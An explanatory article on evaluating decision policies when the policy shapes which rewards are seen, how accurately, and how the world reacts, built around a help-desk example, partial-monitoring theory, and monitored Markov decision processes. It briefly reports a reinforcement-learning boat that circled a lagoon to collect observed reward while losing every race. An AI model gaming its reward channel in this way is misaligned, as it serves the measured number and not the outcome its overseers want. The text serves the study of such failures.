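# Can observed reward be trusted when the policy shapes how reward is observed?

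## The question and a worked example

Policy evaluation means working out how much good a rule for choosing actions does, or would do, from a record of past decisions and their results. Hospitals do this when they compare treatment rules, lenders when they compare rules for granting credit, and search companies when they compare ways of placing advertisements. The simplest method is to keep the current rule if its results so far are good. This compares the recorded results with what other rules would have brought, which is mostly not on record. The comparison is sound under some well-understood conditions, but it can go badly wrong when the current rule has influenced which results were seen, how accurately they were recorded, or how the world behaved in the meantime.

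### Policies, rewards and regret

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, but it applies equally well to a clinic or a loan office. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that assigns an action to each situation. The current policy is the one in use while the record builds up, and an alternative policy is any other that could replace it. A policy's value is the reward expected from following it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines value as the expected sum of rewards from a given starting state.

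That definition has only one kind of reward, but once measurement can fail, we need to distinguish two. True reward is how good an outcome is by the standard the decision-maker cares about. Observed reward is the number that reaches the decision-maker, and it may be missing or wrong. The reward channel is everything between the outcome and that number, including sensors, records, human raters and scoring code. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between true and observed reward with a program that two other researchers had trained on a boat-racing game. The boat circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets each time, and collected a high observed reward while losing every race.

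The usual model of the world in this field is the Markov decision process. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, an average reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving next to state s′. Neither r nor p depends on the policy, so an action taken in a given state has the same average reward and the same probability of leading to each next state, whichever policy chose it. In the simplest version, the contextual bandit, situations arrive independently of what the policy did before. For example, a customer writes in, the policy picks one reply, and one reward follows.

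Regret is how much less reward a learner gets than the best option in a stated comparison class. Everitt and colleagues compare the learner with an optimal policy that knows which environment it is in. They count only true reward, so a policy can have the highest observed reward and still have large regret.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

R(a, π) is the average true reward of action a while policy π is in force. In a Markov decision process, R would not depend on π. Including π as an argument lets us distinguish three numbers.

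- What the current policy π is seen to earn: the average of the observed rewards on the record.
- What one deviation would earn: R(a′, π), the result of taking a different action a′ on one occasion while everybody else still faces π.
- What an alternative policy π′ would earn if adopted outright: the average of R(a, π′) over the actions that π′ takes, since by then π′ is the policy in force.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which deviating to an action and adopting it as a policy lead to different rewards. A manufacturer tests a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and on careful days the fall in accidents presumably outweighs the longer journeys. If the manufacturer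 then puts many careful cars on the roads, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and they cut in front of them and deny them right of way. Journeys become much longer than they were on careful days in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears too. The manufacturer wanted to know the value of a careful policy, but the experiment measured the value of careful actions under a mixed policy. The paper's title refers to Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the chooser's policy.

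### When the record is enough

In this invented example, a help desk answers each customer's message with one of two standard replies. Its current policy chooses at random, sending reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2. Reply A solves the problem 60% of the time and reply B 70% of the time. In 1,000 messages, 800 customers get A, which solves 480 problems, and 200 get B, which solves 140. The policy solves 620 problems in total, for an average reward of 0.62 per message.

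The manager wants to know what "always send B" would earn, without trying it. The standard tool is the inverse-probability estimate:

V(π′) = (1/n) Σ [π′(a|x) / π(a|x)] r

The sum runs over the n recorded messages. For each one, x is the situation, a is the reply sent, r is the observed reward (1 for solved, 0 for not), π(a|x) is the probability that the current policy would choose that reply, and π′(a|x) is the probability that the alternative would choose it. Replies that the alternative would send more often than the current policy does get more weight, and replies that the alternative would never send get zero weight. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

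For "always B", each message that got reply A has weight 0/0.8 = 0 and each message that got B has weight 1/0.2 = 5. The 140 solved B messages add up to 700, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.70, the average reward the policy would get. We can use the same record to evaluate an even mixture of the two replies. The weights are then 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, the weighted total is 300 + 350 = 650, and the estimate is 0.65. Compared with "always B", the current policy has a regret of 0.08 per message, or 80 fewer problems solved per thousand messages.

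Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 messages, the standard error on the current policy's 0.62 is about 0.015, while the standard error on the estimate for "always B" is about 0.055, because that estimate rests on 200 messages that each count five times. If the desk had sent B only 1% of the time, each B message would count 100 times and the standard error would be about 0.26, too large to be useful. This is ordinary noise, and it shrinks as the record grows. With 100,000 messages and B still sent 20% of the time, the standard error for "always B" falls from 0.055 to 0.0055.

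The estimate is right on average under three conditions:

1. Coverage. In every situation, the current policy sometimes takes each action that the alternative would take there.
2. Constant measurement. The reward channel works the same way whatever the policy.
3. No reaction. The environment does not respond to which policy is in force, so that R(a, π) = R(a, π′).

Economists and medical statisticians use a slightly different set of assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists four for judging one treatment rule from data collected under another. The first is positivity, which is another name for coverage. The second is that each treatment label refers to a single well-defined intervention and that one person's outcome does not depend on what others receive. The third, consistency, is that the recorded outcome is the one for the treatment the person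 actually got. The fourth is that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. The help desk meets this last assumption because it picks replies at random. If clerks had saved reply B for the easy messages, part of B's 0.70 would be due to the messages being easy. Rawat's own example is a prevention programme for children with behavioural problems, in which families with low questionnaire scores got more home visits. Comparing families who had many visits with families who had few would mix up the effect of visiting with the need for it. None of the four assumptions covers whether the outcome measure is accurate, so constant measurement has to be stated separately.

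The benchmark case occurs in practice. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports a test on the Bing search engine, where an advertisement must clear a score threshold to appear in the prominent position on the results page. Engineers multiplied the thresholds by a random factor that averaged one and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases, and they collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. They reweighted those pages to estimate how many prominent advertisements, clicks and dollars each page would have brought with thresholds about 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results measured over the same period on separate traffic that used the lower thresholds.

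The engineers, however, asked only how the system would have performed if users and advertisers had not reacted. To match that assumption, they assigned individual page views to each slice, regardless of who was viewing them. The agreement is therefore good evidence for reweighting when coverage holds and measurement stays constant, but the effect of a permanent change, which advertisers would notice and adjust their bids to, remains untested.

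### Unseen reward: the desk chooses its cases

Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold. Coverage, for example, can fail when the desk turns customers away. Of 1,000 cases, the desk accepts the 400 that look easy and solves 360 of them, an observed rate of 0.90. The other 600 customers go elsewhere, and nobody learns what happened to them.

If the desk accepted everyone, it would solve 360 + 600p cases, where p is the share of the rejected cases that it could have solved. The record contains no information about p. If p is 0.4, accepting everyone raises the number of solved cases from 360 to 600 but lowers the observed rate from 0.90 to 0.60. A manager who judges the desk by this rate would conclude that its work had become much worse, even though it was helping far more people.

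The inverse-probability formula gives "accept everyone" a value of 0.36 on this record, because it can count only the 360 successes on file. The true value at p = 0.4 is 0.60. The missing 0.24 is the reward from the cases the desk never took, which make up 60% of the total and would be solved at a rate of 0.4. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that, in general, the estimate is too low by the expected reward on the actions that the current policy never takes.

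The manager knows only that p lies between 0 and 1, so accepting everyone would solve between 360 and 960 cases. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting from such bounds and narrowing them only with assumptions one can defend. The common shortcut is to assume that the missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones, which would set p at 0.9 and predict 900 solved cases. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible for non-randomised data, and it is plainly false at this desk, because staff rejected those cases because they looked hard. If the staff time spent on a case is worth half a solved case, accepting everyone is worthwhile only when p is above 0.5, and the record is compatible with p being above or below that threshold.

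Better software has not removed the difficulty. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that most current estimators can still evaluate only actions that the old policy explored sufficiently.

### Corrupted reward: the desk persuades its customers

Now the desk accepts every message again, and its score is the share of customers who answer yes when asked whether their problem is solved. Under the current policy, staff solve 50% of problems and persuade 80% of the remaining customers that theirs were solved too. The observed reward is 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.90. Under a candid policy, staff would solve 70% of problems and tell the remaining customers that theirs were not solved, for an observed reward of 0.70. Choosing by observed reward therefore favors the current policy, even though it leaves 20 more customers in every hundred with unsolved problems.

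Coverage of both policies does not fix the problem. Suppose the desk tosses a fair coin for each message and follows the persuasive policy on heads and the candid one on tails. The inverse-probability estimate is then 0.90 for the persuasive policy and 0.70 for the candid one. Both figures are correct estimates of observed reward, but they rank the policies in the wrong order.

Suppose instead that the channel is merely noisy. Nobody persuades anyone, but one customer in ten presses the wrong button under either policy. The persuasive policy's true 0.50 would still be observed as 0.50, and the candid policy's 0.70 as 0.66. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, but the order stays the same, as it would for any error rate below one half. The order can reverse when the size of the error depends on the policy. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that most reinforcement-learning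 methods tolerate a noisy channel but that corruption is harder because observed reward may no longer be right on average. They model corruption by adding to the Markov decision process a function that turns true reward into observed reward in each state.

### Reactive environment: the customers adapt

In the last failure, scoring is honest again and the desk accepts every message. Staff propose a new policy of handling each customer's problem entirely themselves instead of sending instructions. They try it on a small random share of messages and solve 72% of the problems, compared with 62% under the current policy, so the manager adopts it for everyone.

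Over the next few months, customers learn that the desk will take on anything. They send problems they would once have taken to a specialist and describe each in a single line. The solved share settles at 0.57, below where it started.

The trial's figure of 0.72 accurately measured how well the new way of working does on the messages customers send while they expect the old one. In the notation above, this is R(a, π), the value of a deviation, but the manager needed R(a, π′). The two are equal in the benchmark case, which is why it is natural to read a small trial as a forecast. Here they differ by 0.15, which turns an apparent gain of 0.10 into a loss of 0.05.

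Machine-learning researchers have studied this failure as performativity since *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) set out a framework for predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes the data seen after deploying a model with settings θ as coming from a distribution D(θ), which depends on those settings. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to decisions over time, letting both the rewards r and the transition probabilities p of a Markov decision process change with the deployed policy. In the standard definition, neither depends on the policy.

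### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Manski separates two problems that most people confuse when they respond to a doubtful number by collecting more observations. Statistical imprecision comes from having a finite sample and vanishes as the sample grows, while an identification problem remains however large the sample is. The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised the distinction in 1949 by asking what would remain unknown if we knew the entire probability distribution that generates the observations. A quantity is identified if knowing that distribution would be enough to determine it.

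Applied to the four versions of the help desk, the thought experiment gives this:

| Version of the desk | What unlimited data would fix | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Success rates of 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, and so the value of any mixture | Nothing |
| Unseen | A 40% acceptance rate and 0.90 solved among accepted cases | p, anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Corrupted | Customer scores of 0.90 and 0.70 | The solved shares of 0.50 and 0.70 |
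| Reactive | 0.62 under the current policy and 0.72 in the small trial | The 0.57 under full adoption |

With a million cases, the selective desk would accept 400,000 and reject 600,000, and the share solved by accepting everyone could still be anywhere between 0.36 and 0.96. Sachdeva and colleagues show how badly missing outcomes can affect a procedure that automatically picks the policy with the best estimate. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its choices on actions the old policy never took, the procedure may select it even with infinite data, because the formula counts those untried actions as zeros, the best possible score on that scale.

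Logging the old policy's action probabilities at least makes lack of coverage detectable, because it shows which actions had zero probability. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* uses this to compute two intervals around each estimate, one that is wide when the sample is too small and another that is wide when the old policy explored too little. Engineers can then tell whether to keep collecting data or change the experiment. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) likewise treats missing coverage as an identification problem and reports a range of values for the alternative policy instead of a single estimate.

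Corrupted scores and reacting customers are harder to detect. At the persuasive desk and the desk with the small trial, the confidence interval narrows as data accumulates, but around a quantity other than the one we want to estimate, and the record may look normal.

Collecting data in a different way does help. The selective desk could accept a random 5% of the cases it now rejects. In a thousand cases, that means 30 hard ones, enough to estimate p with a standard error of about 0.09, and a longer record would then improve the estimate. The persuasive desk could have a technician examine a random sample of closed cases without consulting the customer. The desk with the new policy could introduce it for every customer in one region and wait until their habits settle.

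### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how these failures work and how much harm they do comes from several kinds of research. Theorems in decision theory, game theory and learning theory establish what any method could or could not infer in an exactly specified world, but not how often real organisations face such conditions. In experiments with people, the experimenter can hide an outcome from the participants and still know it, and so can measure the resulting error directly, though usually in short tasks with small stakes. Researchers who train AI systems can write both the true and the observed reward into the environment and then retrain the same system with a different reward channel, but the loophole the system finds is often one the researchers put there.

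Field data come from settings with real stakes and real reactions, but they usually lack the number in dispute. For example, a lender does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The most informative field cases are therefore those in which an audit, an accident or a random exception to the policy revealed the missing number.

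## Theory of rewards the policy leaves unseen

The selective help desk accepted the 400 cases that looked easy and never found out how it would have done on the other 600. Whether such a decision-maker can learn what it is missing depends on which actions reveal which outcomes. Partial monitoring, a branch of learning theory, gives the exact conditions for games with finitely many actions and outcomes.

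### Partial monitoring

A partial-monitoring game consists of two matrices, and the learner knows both in advance. For each combination of action and outcome, the loss matrix gives the loss (a reward with its sign reversed) and the feedback matrix gives the symbol the learner sees. In each round, the environment picks an outcome and the learner picks an action. The learner then sees the matching symbol and incurs the matching loss without seeing the loss or the outcome. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018), an adversary secretly fixes the whole sequence of outcomes beforehand. In *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand, 2024), the environment draws each outcome independently from one unknown distribution.

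Regret here is how much worse the learner does than the best single action. Minimax regret is the regret of the best possible learner on the outcomes that are worst for it. It therefore measures how hard the game is, and a poor learner's regret can be much higher.

The model isolates the problem of unseen reward. The symbols are always accurate and the outcomes do not depend on what the learner does, so the conditions of constant measurement and no reaction both hold by construction.

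### A test for what the learner can find out

To choose between actions a and b, the learner needs only the difference between their expected losses. If ℓ_a and ℓ_b are the rows of the loss matrix for the two actions, and p is the vector of outcome probabilities, then the expected loss of a minus that of b is (ℓ_a − ℓ_b) · p.

By playing an action, the learner observes how often each of its symbols appears. For each action and symbol, we can write a row with a one under every outcome that produces the symbol and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this row by p gives the symbol's frequency. A long record determines these frequencies and nothing else about p. If ℓ_a − ℓ_b lies in the span of the rows, meaning it is a weighted sum of them, then the same weighted sum of the frequencies equals the average loss difference, so the difference is identified.

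If ℓ_a − ℓ_b lies outside the span, some shift of probability between outcomes changes the loss difference but leaves every frequency unchanged. If a and b are equally good in some world, a small shift in one direction makes a better, and one in the opposite direction makes b better. Records from the two resulting worlds look the same, however long they are.

A game is globally observable if every pair of actions passes this test when the learner can use the feedback from all actions. Local observability is stricter and concerns neighbouring actions. Two actions are neighbours if each is best for some range of outcome probabilities and the two ranges share a border. The learner must be able to recover their loss difference from the feedback of those two actions, plus any others that are equally good wherever the two tie. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*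 (2025) explains that, in practice, the learner in a locally observable game can compare two actions using only actions that perform at least as well as they do.

Every finite game falls into one of four classes. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the proof by covering games that earlier work had left out, in which some actions are never the only best choice.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret over T rounds |
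|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever the outcomes | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | about √T |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | about T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | proportional to T |

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 in the easy class (√T) and 10,000 in the hard class (T^(2/3)). The average regret per round shrinks towards zero in both classes as the game goes on, but it does not shrink in the hopeless class.

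The exponent 2/3 arises when the learner must take on extra loss to get information. Suppose it can only learn by taking an action that is never the best one, and it does so m times, with an extra loss of about 1 each time. Its estimate of the loss difference is then off by about 1/√m, and acting on that estimate for T rounds can add about T/√m more. The total, m + T/√m, is smallest when m is proportional to T^(2/3), and the total is then of the same order. In an easy game, the learner avoids this extra loss because it can learn from the same actions that might be best.

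Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example in which the loss for seeing the true label determines the game's class. A spam filter can label a message "spam" or "not spam", with a loss of 1 for a mistake, or it can answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and is the only action that reveals the true label. Always guessing the more common label is wrong at most half the time, so if c is above 1/2, answering "don't know" is never the best action and the game is hard. If c is positive but at most 1/2, answering "don't know" is at least as good as either guess when the two kinds of message are equally common, and the game is easy. If c is zero, the filter should always answer "don't know", and its regret is zero.

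Two popular learning methods also fail in hard games. An optimistic learner picks the action with the best value it still considers plausible. A learner using Thompson sampling draws one plausible world at random and picks the best action in it. Neither ever chooses an action worse than another in every plausible world, even when that action is the only informative one. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, recommend information-directed sampling, which chooses a random mixture of actions that minimises the squared expected regret divided by the information gained. They prove that this method achieves nearly the best possible rate in every class.

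### Accepting and rejecting

The simplest model of the selective desk is a game called apple tasting, in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. Each case is either good or bad, and accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one counts as a loss of 1.

| Action | Loss if good | Loss if bad | Seen if good | Seen if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1 | "good" | "bad" |
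| Reject | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |

The loss difference between accepting and rejecting is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, +1). Averaged over cases, it equals the share of bad cases minus the share of good ones. Accepting has two symbols, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the first row from the second gives (−1, +1), so accepted cases alone identify the difference. Rejecting produces the same blank for both outcomes, so its only row is (1, 1). No multiple of (1, 1) equals (−1, +1), so a record of rejections alone can never show which action is better.

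The learner can estimate the difference in loss between accepting and rejecting by accepting only a small share of cases. If it accepts a random 10% of 1,000 cases and finds 70 good and 30 bad, each accepted case stands for ten. The estimated difference is (10 × 30 − 10 × 70)/1,000 = −0.4, so the loss per case is 0.4 lower for accepting than for rejecting. This is the inverse-probability estimate again, applied to a difference in losses.

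In apple tasting, each action is best for some mixtures of outcomes, the two tie when half the cases are good, and one of them reveals the outcome. This makes apple tasting an easy game, which Heuillet and colleagues confirm with the same calculation. But this classification describes what a good learner could achieve. In the example above, a policy that always rejects loses an extra 0.4 per case, or 400 over 1,000 cases, and gets no feedback that would reveal the loss.

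The test also has to work in each kind of situation. The selective desk gets plenty of feedback from accepting easy cases, but the manager can't use it to learn about hard ones without assuming some link between them. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies how much such a link helps a learner that can also choose the order of its cases. In one example, a company chooses which applicants to interview in order to learn which features of an application matter. The link is the assumption that one rule in a known family labels every case correctly. Depending on how rich the family is, the worst-case number of mistakes over n cases stays constant, grows at most logarithmically, or grows like √n or n.

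An example with n = 10,000 applicants shows where √n comes from. Suppose there are 100 kinds of applicant, with 100 people in each, and the company knows only that either everybody is unsuitable or exactly one kind is suitable. Interviewing one person of each kind wastes 100 interviews if everybody is unsuitable. Skipping a kind saves one interview but risks missing 100 suitable applicants. So even a careful company faces about 100 mistakes in the worst case. A company that interviews nobody may make just as many mistakes without noticing any of them.

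Some companies that serve language models now face the same game. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that can answer a question with a cheap, weak model or query a strong one, whose answer the paper treats as correct. Each query incurs a loss of 1, and serving a wrong answer from the weak model incurs a larger loss, k. The service can find out whether the weak model was right only by querying the strong one. Querying is worthwhile when the weak model's chance of error exceeds 1/k, which is 20% if k is 5. If the service stops querying for some type of question, it stops finding out about errors on that type. The paper assumes that the learner's family of models contains the true one. Under that assumption, the rates √T and T^(2/3) also hold in games where the learner sees a description of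 each case before acting.

### When accepting reveals nothing either

Suppose we keep the losses of apple tasting but remove the feedback from accepting, as when the desk sends an answer and the customer never writes back. Both actions now have only the row (1, 1). The loss difference (−1, +1) is not a multiple of that row, so the game is hopeless.

No learning method can guarantee low regret if the learner never sees the rewards. Consider two possible worlds, one where 80% of cases are good and one where 80% are bad. The learner sees only blanks in both, however long the record, so it accepts the same expected share q of cases in each. The wrong action's expected reward is 0.6 lower per case than the right one's. Over T cases, the learner's expected regret is therefore 0.6(1 − q)T in the first world and 0.6qT in the second. These add up to 0.6T, so at least one of them is 0.3T or more, which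 is 300 per thousand cases.

If the desk adds the option of paying for an audit that reveals the outcome, it can recover the difference. When an audit always costs more than it saves on the case itself, the game is hard, and the desk keeps its total cost lowest by auditing often at first and then auditing a shrinking share of cases.

Heuillet and colleagues tested adaptive checking of this kind in simulations of a ten-class classifier, where the aim was to find which predicted classes had an error rate above a set threshold. After each prediction, the learner could either verify it or leave it unchecked. The learner identified the faulty classes about as well as a fixed plan that used the full verification budget, with between 15% and 73% fewer verifications, depending on the threshold and the pattern of errors. The simulated error rates stayed constant, so the saving might be smaller for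 a classifier whose accuracy drifts after the checks have stopped.

### What bounds can still say

Even in a hopeless game, the decision-maker has some information. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap between Manski's worst-case bounds on the value of accepting everyone equals the share of rejected cases. At the selective desk, the bounds were 360 and 960 solved cases per thousand.

Even weak assumptions can narrow this range. If the manager assumes only that the rejected cases are no easier than the accepted ones, then p, the share of rejected cases that the desk could solve, is at most 0.9, and the upper end falls to 900. Randomly assigning customers to two clerks can narrow the range further. Suppose the more lenient clerk accepts 700 per thousand and solves 500. Because both clerks face the same mix of customers, the desk would solve between 500 and 800 per thousand if it accepted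 everyone. Subtracting the 360 solved easy cases leaves between 140 and 440 from the 600 hard cases, which puts p between 0.23 and 0.73. If handling a case costs half as much as solving one is worth, the break-even point of 0.5 is still inside the range.

The right choice then depends on the decision rule. Under the maximin rule, which picks the action with the best worst case, the desk should keep rejecting hard cases, because accepting them might only waste time. The minimax-regret rule, which Manski has used in much of his work on treatment choice, compares each action with the best one in hindsight. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, accepting all hard cases could lose 0.5 per case, and so could rejecting them all. Accepting half limits the average loss to 0.25 per case, whether p is 0 or 1. If the desk chooses that half at random, it can also estimate p to within about 0.03 from 300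 cases, which is enough to decide how to handle hard cases from the next thousand customers.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Bounds describe a manager who admits to not knowing p, but many managers have a definite belief about it. If the manager thinks the desk could solve 30% of hard cases and handling each one uses resources worth half a solved case, rejecting them is sensible. If the true figure is 70%, rejecting them loses a net 120 solved cases per thousand customers. Nothing on record contradicts the manager's belief, because the record contains no hard cases.

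Game theorists call such a steady state a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it by two conditions: each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy must be a best response to the other players' actual strategies, including what they would do after moves that never occur.

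*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) illustrates this with a simplified economy. A government chooses high or low inflation. It gets 2 points if unemployment is low and 1 point if inflation is low. Unemployment would be low either way, so low inflation would earn 3 points. But the government believes that low inflation causes high unemployment and so would earn only 1 point. It therefore keeps inflation high and earns 2 points, and no observation ever conflicts with its belief.

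They contrast this with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another. In their example, a ruler takes one unit of a peasant's four-unit harvest in peacetime and all four in wartime, and war comes half the time. The peasant expects to keep an average of 1.5 units, so planting is better than eating the seed corn, which has a payoff of 1. An econometrician notices that high taxes bring in 4 units and low taxes 1, and advises high taxes at all times. The peasant then stops planting, and revenue falls from an average of 2.5 units to zero.

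Both governments have false beliefs about a policy they have not tried. The econometrician's error makes the new policy look attractive, so the ruler tries it and discovers the mistake when revenue is lost. The inflation error makes the better policy look bad, so the government never tries it and never learns that it is better. A mistake leads to its own correction when it causes the decision-maker to do something whose results contradict it. Even then, the correction can be slow and expensive.

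Fudenberg and Levine doubt that self-confirming beliefs explain why firms keep their prices fixed, because inflation and rivals' price changes constantly give a firm information about nearby prices. They find the idea more plausible for tax policy, where governments experiment rarely and the effects arrive late and are hard to separate from other influences. Knowing other people's motives can also correct a false belief. A government that understood what employers and workers wanted could work out, without trying it, that low inflation would not raise unemployment.

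Small experiments can mislead, though. In another of their examples, two countries each grant a monopoly to a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other, leaving the first with nothing. An international agency studying these episodes concludes that a monopoly is worth 3.3 per country and that its absence is worth zero. If both countries refused together, the investor would stay in both and each country would generate 4. The record contains cases without a monopoly, but none in which both countries refused, which is the case the agency would need to evaluate.

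### Optimal learners who stop too soon

The government in the inflation example never experiments, but even a decision-maker who weighs the value of information correctly can fail to find the best action. Michael Rothschild showed this in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). In his model, a shop can charge one of two prices and does not know how likely customers are to buy at either. The shop starts with reasonable beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule and experiments the optimal amount. With positive probability, it still settles on the less profitable price for ever.

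Fudenberg and Levine use a simpler version. A familiar option always gives a reward of 0, and a new one gives +1 on a success and −1 on a failure. The learner values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, so a higher δ means more patience. They simulated 10,000 runs for each setting and measured the share of discounted time the learner spent on the truly better option.

| Learner's initial estimate for the new option | True average | δ | Share of time on the better option |
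|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.9 | 0.506 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −0.2 | +0.9 | 0.9 | 0.965 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.102 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.392 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 |

A learner who starts out too optimistic about the new option always tries it and gradually discovers the mistake. One who starts out too pessimistic either never tries it or, if patient enough, has some chance of learning the truth. Even at δ = 0.9, the learner who expects −0.5 never tries an option that would have yielded +0.5 on average, and so forgoes 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 units of discounted reward over an infinite future.

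The patient learner with an estimate of −0.2 does try the new option. Its initial belief is equivalent to having seen two successes and three failures, and the optimal rule at δ = 0.9 is to give up once failures outnumber successes by two. The new option succeeds 60% of the time, so the first try has a 40% chance of failing. That failure would bring the count to two successes and four failures, and the learner would return to the familiar option permanently. Later failures can have the same effect. By the standard formula for a random walk, the chance that failures ever get two ahead is 0.4/0.6, so the learner abandons the better option about two-thirds of the time.

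In this example, every learner who gives up underestimates the new option, because learners who overestimate it after lucky results keep playing and correct the error. Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that it leads most Bayesian learners to underestimate an option.

More patience reduces the danger but does not remove it for any fixed δ below 1. This is consistent with the √T guarantee for easy games, because a learner with minimax regret of √T keeps testing an option that looks inferior, at a rate that falls over time. Rothschild's shop maximises discounted profit, and by that standard it is right to stop testing.

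### When no available model is right

The results so far assume that at least one of the beliefs open to the learner is true. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo dropped this assumption in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016). In their equilibrium, each player acts optimally given a belief. Among the models the player considers, that belief is the best fit to the data that the players' own strategies generate. Best fit means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Even the best-fitting model may not match what the player sees.

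Suppose the help desk can spend one or two hours on each case, and an hour costs as much as 0.3 of a solved case. One hour solves 50% of cases and two hours solve 70%, so one hour is better, with a net value of 0.20 against 0.10. But the manager is convinced that results are proportional to time, with each hour adding the same share b. When staff spend two hours on every case, the manager estimates from the record that b = 0.35. An hour then appears to bring 0.35 for a cost of 0.30, so the manager keeps the two-hour rule.

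Random exploration does not correct this manager's mistake. If staff spend only one hour on a random 10% of cases, the best-fitting b rises from 0.35 to about 0.354, and two hours still look better. The record now shows that one hour solves 50% of cases, not 35%, but the manager's model cannot represent both the one-hour and two-hour results. With this coverage, the data contain the right answer, and averaging each group separately would reveal it.

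### Pressing a button to see the reward

Partial monitoring has no states, so the learner can take an informative action in any round. In many tasks, though, the learner must first reach a position from which it can see the reward. Monitored Markov decision processes, introduced in 2024, extend the standard model to cover such tasks. They add a second process alongside the environment, called the monitor, which has its own states, actions and penalties. After each step the learner sees either the true reward or a mark that means "unobserved", but the reward counts towards its total either way.

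*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a simple example. A robot starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. It can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button that turns on monitoring, and it loses 1 unit of reward for every step monitoring stays on. If future rewards are given enough weight, the best policy is to go straight to the large coin without pushing the button. This policy earns the highest true reward, but the robot observes no reward from the coin.

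An optimistic robot starts with the same high estimate for both coins and expects pressing the button only to reduce its total reward. So it walks to the nearer coin, doesn't see the reward, has no reason to lower its estimate, and does the same every time. Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from reward-seeking. Their algorithm regularly picks the combination of state and action it has tried least often and goes to try it, whatever reward it expects. It does this less often as it gains experience. They prove that it eventually finds an optimal policy if the robot can reach every state from every other, the monitor never shows a false reward, and every reward is visible under some circumstances.

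The last condition fails if a supervisor is never present at night or a sensor does not cover part of a building. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls such problems unsolvable because many different reward functions would produce the same observations. If no reward is ever visible, any policy could be the best one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls this case "hopeless", a term also used in partial monitoring.

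Kazemipour and colleagues can still give a guarantee for unsolvable problems. They assume that every reward the learner can never see has the lowest possible value, and look for the best policy under that assumption. This is the maximin rule, under which the help desk rejects hard cases. A pessimistic learner might assume the worst about rewards it could have seen with more effort, so their algorithm uses some episodes only to try to observe rewards it has not yet seen, and acts on the pessimistic assumption in the rest.

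With high probability, the resulting policy is within ε of the best worst-case value on all but a limited number of steps. Up to logarithmic factors, that number is

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

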